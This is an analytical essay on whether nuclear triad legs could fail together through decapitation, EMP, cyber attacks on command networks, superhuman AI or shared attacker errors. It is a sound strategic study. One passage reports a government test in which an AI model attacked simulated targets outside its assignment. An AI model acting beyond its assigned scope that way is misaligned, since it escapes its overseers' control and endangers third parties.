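Edelman now considers decapitation "the only plausible theory of victory in nuclear war", and Chinese and Russian tests of anti-satellite weapons worry him. This explains why an attacker would be interested in command networks, but it isn't evidence that an attack on them would succeed. He concedes that the possibility may be slight, but argues that it still justifies paying for mobile command posts, since the enemy knows where the fixed ones are.

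### Whether an electromagnetic pulse could paralyse the triad

A nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that disrupts or damages electronics over a wide area. Peter Pry, a former chief of staff of the Congressional EMP Commission, argued in *Add two more legs to our nuclear triad*, published in The Hill, that weapons designed to strengthen this effect "could paralyze the Triad", including submarines at sea. In *Surprise Attack*, Pry (2020) wrote that the pulse could keep American submarines from launching without damaging them, by cutting off their messages, because their crews do not carry the codes they would need to launch without an order from outside.

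Parts of this argument have good support. Hamre and colleagues expected an electromagnetic pulse to impair the command system and found that only a small fraction of it was protected in 1981. The move to digital electronics was making the problem worse. Nuclear explosions can also disturb the upper atmosphere and block some radio frequencies for hours or days.

But the same study reported that experts disagreed about how much damage a pulse would do. Some expected prompt, widespread disruption, and others were less pessimistic. The disturbed atmosphere would interfere less with higher radio frequencies, and Hays says that the main American command aircraft are now protected against EMP. Submarines can receive orders in several ways, so cutting them off would require every channel to fail.

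Pry argues that the protection is too weak. He says that the new weapons can produce fields of 100,000 volts per metre and that American nuclear forces are protected against 50,000 at most. Even if both numbers are right, equipment doesn't necessarily fail as soon as a pulse exceeds its design standard. Safety margins would differ between systems, so some might survive when others failed.

Pry's case for keeping land-based missiles is also hard to reconcile with the claim. He describes the 400 American silo missiles as able to launch within minutes of a surprise attack, and as having the most secure communications in the triad. If so, a pulse that cut off the submarines might still leave the silos able to fire. Public evidence cannot settle the matter because, as *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* pointed out in 2021, nobody has tested the whole American command system in a real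 nuclear environment. EMP could plausibly make several links fail together, but the evidence that it would silence all three legs is weak.

### Retaliating without a new order

Cutting communications prevents retaliation only if crews must receive a message before they can launch. Several states have made arrangements in case their crews are cut off.

British submarine commanders must judge when to open the prime minister's sealed "letter of last resort". According to Lalwani, the letter may order retaliation, but an attacker cannot know what it says. If Pry is right about the American codes, losing contact would stop an American submarine from firing, but it could be part of the evidence that leads a British one to fire.

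According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviet Union's Perimeter system used both sensors and human judgement. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

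Winter-Levy describes Perimeter as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous and say a person had to take the last step. The difference affects how reliable the system would have been, because that person might have refused or might not have survived. Both accounts describe the Cold War system, so they are weak evidence about what Russia would do today.

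The British and Soviet arrangements both require signs of a nuclear attack, so a cyber attack that silenced the leadership without any explosions might not activate either. They were meant for a combination of explosions and silence from the leadership, which a disarming strike would normally involve.

A leader can also delegate launch authority in advance. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Delegation makes decapitation less useful to an attacker, but it increases the danger that someone will use a weapon without permission. Hays calls this tension the "always/never" rule, under which weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

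How well these arrangements separate the legs depends on their design. If one official in one bunker backs up the whole force, the bunker becomes a new common cause of failure. A letter aboard a submarine doesn't have this weakness, but it protects only the submarine leg. In either case, the attacker's uncertainty helps the defender. If an attacker thinks each of three legs has an independent 30 per cent chance of retaliating without orders, it should expect a 66 per cent chance that at least one will, even after it completely destroys central command.

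### Delaying retaliation or preventing it

A cyber attack on command networks might delay the victim's response, but the delay is useful only if the attacker can destroy the forces before the victim recovers. Each type of force takes a different amount of time to destroy.

| Target | What the attacker must do during the delay | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers at their bases | Strike before they take off | Minutes |
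| Silo missiles, garaged launchers, docked submarines | Strike before they fire or leave | Up to half an hour |
| Mobile launchers in the field | Find and strike each one | Perhaps hours, with good tracking |
| Submarines at sea | Find, follow and sink each one | Weeks or months |

A short delay could leave weapons at known locations vulnerable together. Hamre and colleagues warned that if sabotage confused the warning system for a few tens of minutes, bombers, tankers and command aircraft might all be destroyed on the ground. The same delay could prevent silo missiles from being launched on warning. Forces at low readiness, like Russia's in Lieber and Press's model, could lose every leg this way.

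China might be especially vulnerable to early delays in its orders. It seems to store most of its warheads apart from their launchers, so crews would need orders to arm the missiles before they could fire them. An attacker that interrupted those first orders could catch many warheads still in storage.

A short delay would barely help an attacker against submarines at sea. In Stefanick's simplified search, the hunters have a 1.6 per cent chance of finding a given submarine in a day. If satellites made the search ten times faster, that chance would rise to 15 per cent, but the chance of finding all five submarines in one day would still be less than one in 10,000.

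The attacker would therefore have to keep the victim silent for much longer, while the victim repaired its links and looked for a surviving successor. Suppose the victim has a 10 per cent chance each day of restoring enough contact to order retaliation. With Stefanick's ordinary search, the attacker has about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding all five submarines before that happens. If the search is ten times faster and the victim's daily chance is unchanged, the attacker's chance rises to 28 per cent, but it would still have to sink them all.

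An attacker that permanently cut off communication with missile submarines would not need to find them, but it would have to be sure that the loss was permanent. The submarines can stay submerged for months. Hamre and colleagues worried that American command aircraft would eventually have to land and might find no usable runways, and they examined truck-mounted command posts that could take over from the aircraft. A state with such posts can restore communication after the first attack, and one message received by a surviving submarine would be enough to order retaliation.

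An attack on command can very strongly correlate success against the silos, the bombers and any submarines in port, but it has little effect on submarines on patrol unless communications stay down. Under the Fréchet bounds, the chance of disarming every leg still cannot exceed the chance of disarming the hardest one. Only a permanent loss of command, with no arrangement for crews to act without orders, would remove that limit.

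### What AI cyber tests show

In 2021, many senior American military leaders considered the cyber threat to NC3 "fairly minimal", according to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*. The article attributes this view to the layout of the network, whose parts communicate over fixed, hardwired connections and have few links to the outside world. New components had to fit into this old structure, and engineers added each one separately because the system never had a common technical design.

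Winter-Levy gave further reasons for doubt. Nuclear states probably protect these networks better than almost any others, and different parts of the networks use different software and frequencies. An attacker could not rehearse on the real target and would probably need to stay inside a network for a long time, which increases the risk of discovery. A victim that discovered the intrusion might treat it as the start of a nuclear attack and raise its alert level, which would reduce the chance of success against every leg.

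Accidental failures are one reason to worry about an attack on command networks. In 2010, one badly installed circuit card cut off launch crews in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for an hour, a number equal to an eighth of today's deployed silo force. The same 2021 article reports that American government testers used fairly simple tools to take control of weapons systems under development, and worked largely undetected. It also warns that networks which organisations describe as isolated often have outside connections.

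AI has become much better at cyber operations since then. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability under the company's own safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of the model before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), that version completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

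A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or components from outside suppliers. The result is relevant to military networks because even a disconnected system needs equipment from such suppliers. However, the rate depends on both how often the model chose to attack without being asked and how often it succeeded, and the targets were simulated, so it does not estimate how often the model could break into such a system.

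Neither the test nor OpenAI's classification shows that AI could silence a nuclear force. An AI attacking NC3 would face secret designs and old, specialised equipment, and it would have to disable several different networks at about the same time. A failed attempt could also put the victim on alert, which is not a risk in a test. Defenders can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, and Winter-Levy regards it as an open question which side will gain more. The 2026 evidence is a good reason to raise the estimated risk to modern, connected networks. It justifies a smaller increase for isolated and varied networks, but nobody can estimate the size of that increase well from public information.

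### Whether modernisation is making command more uniform

The isolation that reassured commanders in 2021 may not last. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2014 that the military was moving from hardwired connections to a networked system based on internet protocols. Later plans called for closer links between nuclear and conventional command. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* predicts that the components will exchange information more easily as a result.

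Hays describes the same trend in 2026. New ground systems will process data from many networks, and the Pentagon wants to design the command system as a whole instead of one platform at a time. The current protected communications satellites already carry mostly conventional military traffic, although the government certified them for nuclear use. An enemy that attacked those satellites to win a conventional battle could also weaken nuclear command.

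Some changes reduce this risk. The United States has relied on a few large warning satellites, which General John Hyten, another former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". It is now adding many smaller ones in several orbits, so that losing any one would matter less. This helps against attacks on individual satellites, but would help less against a flaw in software they all shared.

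Keeping the old system isn't a safe alternative. In 2019 Hyten called it resilient and reliable but said its ability to function would be in question within about a decade. Edelman reports that many parts have already been in use far longer than planned.

Modernisation could therefore make each channel more reliable while making all of them more likely to fail together. If three old channels each have an independent 20 per cent chance of failing in an attack, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent. If three new channels each have only a 10 per cent chance of failing, but half of those failures come from a cause that disables all three, the beta-factor formula puts the chance that all three fail at about 5 per cent. That is about six times the chance for the old channels.

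In this example, the new network is safer only if shared causes account for less than about 7 per cent of each channel's failures. Public sources do not give the real share, and the Pentagon may not know it. A defender could reduce the share by keeping at least one channel that uses different equipment and software from the rest, even if that channel is slow and can carry only a short order.

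## Whether general superhuman AI would turn many obstacles into one

A general superhuman AI could help an attacker design and build a separate weapon against each leg of the triad. It would be a different kind of common cause from a shared sensor or command network, because it would not need to act on the legs directly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". But the technologies the paper suggests it might produce are still separate ones, including sensors that make the ocean transparent, a way of pinpointing mobile launchers and a missile shield.

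Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones (discussed in Goldstein and Salib, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025). The same weapon would then threaten several legs of the triad. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers drones that would block launch mechanisms with small explosions. He thinks they would probably miss some weapons, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads ready to launch. Flying drones also couldn't reach a submarine deep underwater, so the attacker would need another method at sea.

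### The argument from falling costs

Pimpale makes the most detailed case for the single-cause view. He argues that cost rather than physics has kept disarming strikes out of reach. He starts from the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing investment. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and a rival without such AI still pays $1 million for each missile, the defender gains the advantage. Similar savings on satellites and underwater drones would weaken several of the rival's protections at once.

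However, the example requires the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while Pimpale's main forecast is that costs will fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and the outcome would then depend on which side could spend more.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how far costs could fall. Research and development takes 28 per cent of spending at one and 48 per cent at the other, and sales and administration take about a fifth at both. Most of this is desk work that AI might do. He adds that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Design and testing explain most of the difference.

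These accounts fit a smaller saving more easily than a tenfold one. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, 31 to 51 per cent of the original cost would remain, so the price would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of producing and launching the hardware, including welding, assembly and materials, by 68 to 80 per cent. Some of that reduction could come from cheaper components, since part of their price also covers desk work. But Pimpale's forecast doesn't include better robots, so a tenfold fall looks optimistic.

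AI would also speed up some projects much more than others. In his longer essay, Pimpale points out that research eventually has to wait for experiments, however capable the AI is. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Suppose two projects would each take ten years without AI. One is software that finds launchers in satellite images, and thinking and coding take up 95 per cent of the time. The other is a fleet of drones for following submarines, and thinking and coding take up only half the time, with the rest spent on construction and sea trials. If AI thinks and codes a hundred times faster than people, the software takes about seven months and the fleet about five years. Both projects finish sooner, but they now finish more than four years apart.

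The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit, and Pimpale imagines adding about 100,000 in orbit. He thinks the whole effort would take two to five years once one state had a large enough lead in AI. Even he doesn't expect a single breakthrough to be enough, because the attacker would have to simultaneously delay launch on warning, neutralise most of the hidden forces and intercept whatever survived.

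### Whether a long list of obstacles misleads

A sceptic might give each of those three tasks a modest probability and multiply them to get a small probability that all three succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, considers this style of reasoning very unreliable and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the fallacy with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

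Arbital acknowledges that 2 per cent might have been a reasonable estimate in 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The clearer mistake was not raising the odds for the later stages, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed. If Silver had started at 50 per cent and raised the odds to 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90 per cent at the later stages, he would have got 13 per cent.

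The article gives several other reasons why long lists of stages produce estimates that are too low. People don't change their minds enough when they only imagine that an earlier stage has succeeded. They avoid assigning very high probabilities, they overlook alternative routes to the same result, and someone who wants a low answer can always add another stage. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

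He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had estimated each step's probability assuming that all the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, he gave little weight to the risk that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would probably have cheap and powerful computers. Kaufman agreed that this kind of updating is difficult. But businesses often estimate their number of future customers step by step, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the total.

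Kaufman is right that the method is sound. The chain rule is exact for any number of stages, so a long list gives a wrong estimate only if the probabilities aren't properly conditioned on the earlier stages or some stages aren't necessary.

Pimpale's six requirements for a disarming strike include destroying the submarines and intercepting surviving missiles, but an attacker that could do either perfectly would not need the other against the submarine leg.

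Conditioning is harder because the analyst has to imagine what kind of attacker would have passed the earlier stages. An attacker that had tracked every mobile launcher might have a superhuman AI, in which case its odds against submarines should rise considerably. But it might only have become very good at reading satellite images, which would be little evidence about its sonar. Conditional probabilities can therefore still multiply to a small number, provided the analyst has weighed both explanations by their likelihood.

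Published estimates can be unclear about whether their probabilities are conditional, and Delaney's own forecast is an example. He gives probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 per cent to three claims about whether threats of sabotage will slow American AI development, and multiplies them to get about 25 per cent. He calls the probabilities conditional but also describes the claims as "largely independent". If the probabilities are conditional, 25 per cent is correct. If they are not, the chance that all three claims are true could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

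### What remains separate once the capability exists

Suppose that a general superhuman capability has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and that no attack on any leg can succeed without it. If it arrives, each of the three legs has an independent 60 per cent chance of falling. Each leg's overall chance of falling is then 30 per cent, and the chance that all three fall is 0.5 × 0.6³, or 11 per cent. An analyst who treated the legs as independent and multiplied their overall chances would get 3 per cent.

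| Chance against each leg if the capability arrives | Overall chance against each leg | Product of the overall chances | Correct joint chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 3% | 11% |
| 80% | 40% | 6% | 26% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 11% | 43% |

In every row, the correct answer is four times the product. If the capability arrives with probability *c* and each leg then falls with probability *q*, the correct answer is *cq*³ and the product is (*cq*)³, so the product is too low by a factor of 1/*c*². The size of the error therefore depends only on *c*. If the capability had a 90 per cent chance of arriving, the product would be too low by a factor of only 1.2.

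People who agree that AI is a common cause can still disagree about whether the joint probability is 11 or 43 per cent, depending on how much of the work against each leg they think remains separate after the capability arrives. The 11 per cent is also less certain than the 43 per cent. If the legs need not be independent once the capability exists, a 60 per cent chance of success against each leg allows an overall joint probability from zero to 30 per cent, while a 95 per cent chance allows only about 43 to 48 per cent.

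Physics and hardware are the best reasons to expect that defeating each leg would still take separate work, because even a superhuman AI would need different sensors at sea and on land. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines that aren't connected to any network, so nobody can hack them directly. They warn against underrating AI, but think the next most common mistake is to imagine an AI so powerful that it can do anything.

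In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests asking what materials each route to dominance would need. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium. By the same test, searching the ocean requires a fleet of sensors and drones, and intercepting missiles requires a large number of interceptors. An AI lead would probably help with cyber operations long before it produced the fleet or the interceptors.

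Other common objections make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but don't support the separate-breakthroughs view. In the 80,000 Hours interview, for example, Winter-Levy said that armed forces adopt new technology slowly because they must test it, rewrite their doctrine and change their bureaucracies. But the same government would have to do this for the attack on every leg, so learning to adopt AI quickly would improve its odds against all of them.

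| Obstacle | How far the legs share it |
|---|---|
| Cost of design and software | Largely shared |
| Slow military adoption | Largely shared |
| Planning and coordination | Largely shared |
| Factories, rockets and shipyards | Partly shared, and the projects may compete for them |
| Detection at sea and on land | Mostly separate |
| The defender's hiding methods | Mostly separate |

AI would probably make the shared obstacles at the top of the table easier to overcome, though slow adoption and poor coordination are not purely technical problems. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the design of military drones as a well-defined technical task, but describe securing supply chains and adapting military organisations as "wicked problems", which technical fixes alone don't solve.

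The 2026 essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two views. It argues that an attacker is unlikely to defeat nuclear deterrence only by destroying the weapons. The attacker would have to destroy the submarines simultaneously and might need to use many of its warheads on large areas of ocean, while the defender could cheaply add camouflage and decoys. But the essay presents as plausible a combined effort in which the attacker destroys most of the weapons and missile defence stops the rest.

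If missile defence can stop a few surviving missiles, the attacker needs less success against each leg, which moves the estimate from the top row of the first table towards the bottom. But building that defence would be another very large project. The essay reports that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably. The Trump administration estimates that its planned Golden Dome shield will take three years to build, which the essay calls generous. A rival could add warheads or sabotage the shield in that time.

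### How general AI ability is

The best public evidence for a single underlying capability comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many standard tests into a single scale of general capability. A model's position on that scale predicts its scores on the individual tests well, which would be unlikely if the tests measured unrelated abilities.

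Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to 39 of these benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The largest component captures about half the variation, and its weights are all positive, so models with a high value tend to do well on every test. A much smaller component distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks with software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The analysis dates from the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, so newer models may have a different pattern.

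Epoch gives two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models improve at all of them only because developers work on each one. The benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and considers the large sums developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence for it.

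In a deep world, an AI that excelled at public scientific problems would probably also be good at interpreting sonar. In a contingent world, it might need separate training data for each military task, and the defender would control some of that data. Winter-Levy said that an AI for missile defence would need reliable examples of enemy decoys, which rivals have good reason to hide. Rivals could also alter their missile tests to mislead an AI trained on the results. A rich attacker might still succeed against every leg in a contingent world, but it would have to pay for each ability separately.

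Epoch AI has also measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the models. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The strong correlation across categories supports the single-cause view, but Epoch warns that much of it may come from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 would outrank one from 2019 on almost any two tests, even if the abilities they measured had improved for separate reasons.

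These benchmarks also test work that a computer can do alone, not whether an organisation can build and operate a fleet of drones. Pimpale says that today's models have poor visual abilities and often make mistakes in physical reasoning. He blames a lack of training data, because people seldom write about everyday physical reasoning, and expects the models to improve rapidly once laboratories commission the data. If he is right, the weakness is temporary, but fixing it takes the kind of separate investment that Epoch associates with a contingent world.

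Pimpale also expects progress in different fields to be correlated, but abilities that improve at the same rate can still reach the same level years apart. Suppose that AI's abilities at software and at hardware design both double every six months, and that its hardware design ability starts at a thirty-second of the level of its software ability. Hardware design will then reach any given level five doublings, or two and a half years, after software does.

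Both views have some historical support. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Its examples include the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant navigation that also transformed naval warfare, and steamships and quinine, which extended European military power, although these were two unrelated inventions. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread. A state's ability to adopt such a technology widely often mattered more than its ability to invent it.

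The evidence supports treating general superhuman AI as a strong common cause of progress in software, data analysis and design. The evidence is much weaker for sensors, factories and military operations, and defeating the hardest leg, submarines on patrol, depends heavily on all three.

### When capabilities arrive and how they perform

AI could make weapons against all three legs available at about the same time (correlated arrival). It could also make those weapons succeed or fail together on the day of the attack (correlated performance). Epoch's comparisons of old and new models are mainly evidence about arrival. Assessing correlated performance would require knowing whether the failure of one weapon makes another built with the same AI more likely to fail.

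Arrival matters because a triad works as a hedge only if its owner can fix one vulnerable leg before the others become vulnerable too. Suppose that an attacker will develop a weapon against each of three legs at a random time in the next 30 years, and that each weapon works for three years before the defender finds an answer. All three legs are vulnerable at once only if the weapons arrive within three years of one another. If the arrival times are independent, the chance of this is:

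3*r*² − 2*r*³

Here *r* is the defender's response time divided by the period in which the weapons may arrive. With a response time of three years and a period of 30 years, *r* is 0.1 and the chance is 2.8 per cent. If AI shortens the period to five years and the defender still needs three years to respond, the chance rises to 65 per cent. If AI also cuts the response time to six months, *r* is 0.1 again and the chance falls back to 2.8 per cent.

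Winter-Levy made the same point without the formula, saying that the critical question is whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt to them. The danger is greatest in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. He thinks some constraints would remain even then, because a military would still have to test new systems and rehearse thousands of steps, and its leaders would have to be willing to attack. Meanwhile, the defender could disperse its existing forces without waiting for new technology.

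The defender would get more warning of threats to some legs than to others. Winter-Levy noted that a state could use AI to analyse intelligence it already collects without a rival noticing, whereas a rival would see it filling the ocean with sensors or building a large missile shield. A defender that saw such construction would have some time to protect its submarines, but it might not know that AI analysis had already made its mobile launchers vulnerable.

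The AI might also be hard to detect. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute article says that nothing similar would detect the first superintelligence. The article also predicts that any decisive lead in finding hidden forces would be brief and hard to assess. A brief lead helps an attacker only if the attacker recognises the opportunity in time to use it.

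An attacker that has all three weapons still needs each of them to work. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 22 per cent. Multiplying this by the 65 per cent chance that all three legs are vulnerable at once gives a 14 per cent chance of complete success. Rough seas might disrupt the search for submarines while missiles still strike the silos accurately, which would help keep the outcomes independent. If one AI planned every part of the attack, a mistake by that AI would make the outcomes more correlated.

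### A rival with its own AI

If the means to defeat all three legs arrived together, a rival with its own AI would be in less danger because it could respond faster. Delaney argues that the gap between the two sides' AI matters more than which side first crosses some threshold of superintelligence. He thinks China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. But a small gap might widen if the leader's AI could improve itself faster than the rival's.

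*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent because China has its own AI industry, even though China has fewer warheads than Russia and a less developed triad. China could use the attacker's remaining uncertainty to gain time to strengthen its forces, which would in turn gain it more time. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its position will weaken unless another country supplies it with advanced models. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces. By this reasoning, a country's AI industry could eventually matter more than the number of legs in its triad.

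A rival's AI could also make the attacker's weapons less effective, by improving decoys or repairing weaknesses in command networks. This would lower each leg's chance of falling, but it could make the outcomes more dependent if one AI system protected all the legs. Suppose the system has an even chance of working, and each leg has a 30 per cent chance of falling if it works and a 90 per cent chance if it fails, with the outcomes otherwise independent. Each leg then falls in 60 per cent of attacks, and all three fall in 38 per cent. The rival is still much safer than it would be without the system, when all three would fall in 73 per cent of attacks. If each leg instead had its own system, equally likely to work and independent of the others, all three would fall in 22 per cent.

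A weaker rival could also attack the common cause. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. If one AI project lies behind the threats to every leg, delaying it delays them all. Pimpale thinks that several kinds of cyberattack together might set the leader back by a few months, but that sabotage is useful only early on. Trained models are relatively cheap to run, and destroying data centres would not remove weapons the leader had already built with the models' help. Once those weapons existed, the defender would have to protect each leg separately.

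## Errors that the attacker's forces would share

A common cause can also help the defender. If an attacker relies on one warhead design or one AI against several legs, a single fault can leave weapons intact in all of them. The most detailed public work on shared faults comes from the Cold War debate over whether the Soviet Union could destroy America's missile silos. It covers only one leg, but much of the reasoning applies to a whole triad.

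### How 86 per cent became 45

In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) examined a Soviet attack on the 1,000 silos that held American Minuteman missiles. They calculated that one perfectly reliable Soviet warhead had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Two warheads would have an 86 per cent chance if they succeeded or failed independently, because both would fail 14 per cent of the time (0.37 × 0.37). If they always failed together, the chance would stay at 63 per cent.

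Bunn and Tsipis thought 75 per cent reliability was more plausible for Soviet missiles than perfect reliability, which lowered the result for two warheads to 72 per cent. They found that this would fall to 66 per cent if accuracy were 10 per cent worse than the attacker expected, or to 68 per cent if silos were instead 20 per cent stronger than expected.

They also allowed for interference between warheads, which analysts call fratricide. The first explosion over a silo produces radiation, violent winds and a cloud of debris, any of which can destroy a second warhead or throw it off course. This is a form of negative dependence, because one warhead's explosion makes the next warhead less likely to succeed. The problems in the table are cumulative, so each is added to those above it.

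| Assumption | Chance of destroying a silo with two warheads |
|---|---|
| Perfect reliability | 86% |
| 75 per cent reliability | 72% |
| Light interference between warheads | 65% |
| Accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo strength all worse for the attacker than expected | 45% |
| Warheads also land, on average, about 280 metres off target | 31% |

The article's text and the caption of its table give different sizes for the errors in explosive power and silo strength, so the last two results are approximate. Bunn and Tsipis conceded that the attacker might be unlikely to get every estimate wrong at once, but they found that any two of the four bad surprises, combined with interference, would bring the result below 55 per cent. If each surprise had an independent 10 per cent chance (an invented number), at least two would occur in about one attack in 20, and all four in one attack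 in 10,000.

### Random error and bias

Wrong estimates matter so much because they affect the whole force. Suppose the attacker really has a 72 per cent chance of destroying each of the 1,000 silos, and the outcomes are independent. It would then expect to destroy 720, and 95 times in a hundred the number would fall between about 690 and 750. Destroying only 450 would be practically impossible unless something went wrong for many warheads together.

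Bunn and Tsipis distinguished random error from bias. Random error scatters warheads around their average point of impact. Bias is the distance between that average point and the target. If the attacker's map places a group of silos 20 metres too far south, every warhead aimed at them will tend to land 20 metres too far south. Prevailing winds over a missile field, or a mistake about the Earth's gravity along the flight path, can have the same effect.

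If the warheads' errors are independent, an attack with 2,000 warheads amounts to 2,000 trials, and good and bad luck largely even out. If all the warheads share an error completely, the attack amounts to only one trial. Bunn and Tsipis compared this to rolling dice. The average of 2,000 rolls is almost certain to be close to 3.5, but a single roll can easily be a one.

The Soviet warheads could destroy a silo from about 300 metres away, so a bias of less than 100 metres hardly affected the result. Bunn and Tsipis thought peacetime testing could remove the largest biases in the guidance system, but they were more worried about biases that would appear only on the real flight paths.

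Some shared errors would protect only one leg. A bias of 280 metres in where warheads land could save many silos, but it would matter much less at an airfield or a naval base, where aircraft and docked submarines have little protection from a nearby explosion. A fault in a widely used warhead design could save weapons in all three places. A mistake about the defender's readiness could do the same if it led the attacker to strike bases that the bombers, submarines and mobile launchers had already left.

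### The Congressional Budget Office's range of outcomes

Bunn and Tsipis did not estimate how likely their bad cases were. The Congressional Budget Office had tried to do so five years earlier in *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978). It used a computer model of a Soviet attack on all 1,054 American silos and ran each version 25 times, varying the accuracy, reliability and explosive power of the Soviet weapons and the strength of the silos. The table gives the results for three levels of accuracy, measured by the distance from the target within which half the warheads would land.

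| Soviet accuracy | Share of American missiles expected to survive | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) | 60% | 45–70% |
| 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) | 45% | 30–60% |
| 600 feet (about 180 metres) | under 10% | 5–25% |

The width of the intervals implies that the Budget Office treated all four of these uncertainties as shared, although it did not describe any of them that way. If each silo had an independent 60 per cent chance of surviving, the first interval would be about five percentage points wide. It is actually 25 points wide, which is plausible only if each run of the model applied the same accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo strength to most or all of the force.

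The ends of the intervals are rough, because only one or two of the 25 runs fall in the most extreme 5 per cent at either end. In the last row, with the most accurate missiles, the Soviet Union could expect to leave fewer than 100 American missiles, but it faced a 5 per cent chance of leaving about 250. When an attacker expects to destroy nearly everything, a shared error can make the result much worse but only slightly better.

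Leitenberg (1985) surveyed more than 40 published models of American and Soviet nuclear exchanges in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*. He thought most estimates greatly exaggerated how many American missiles a Soviet attack would destroy, because they oversimplified the attack and ignored major uncertainties. One uncertainty was how reliable and accurate missiles would be if a state launched a huge number at once. He considered the results of an American strike on Soviet silos just as unclear.

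None of these percentages applies to a modern attack. Bunn and Tsipis expected that missiles twice as accurate would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos, even after interference and bad surprises. But a disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of them, and shared errors affect the chance of that in a more complicated way.

Suppose an attacker has a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each of 400 silo missiles if its estimates are right, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared error lowers this to 80 per cent. Averaged over both cases, each missile has about a 98 per cent chance of being destroyed. If failures were independent at that rate, the attacker would destroy all 400 about three times in 10,000. Because the failures are concentrated in the cases with a shared error, it destroys all 400 in 86 per cent of attacks, but in one attack in ten about 80 missiles survive.

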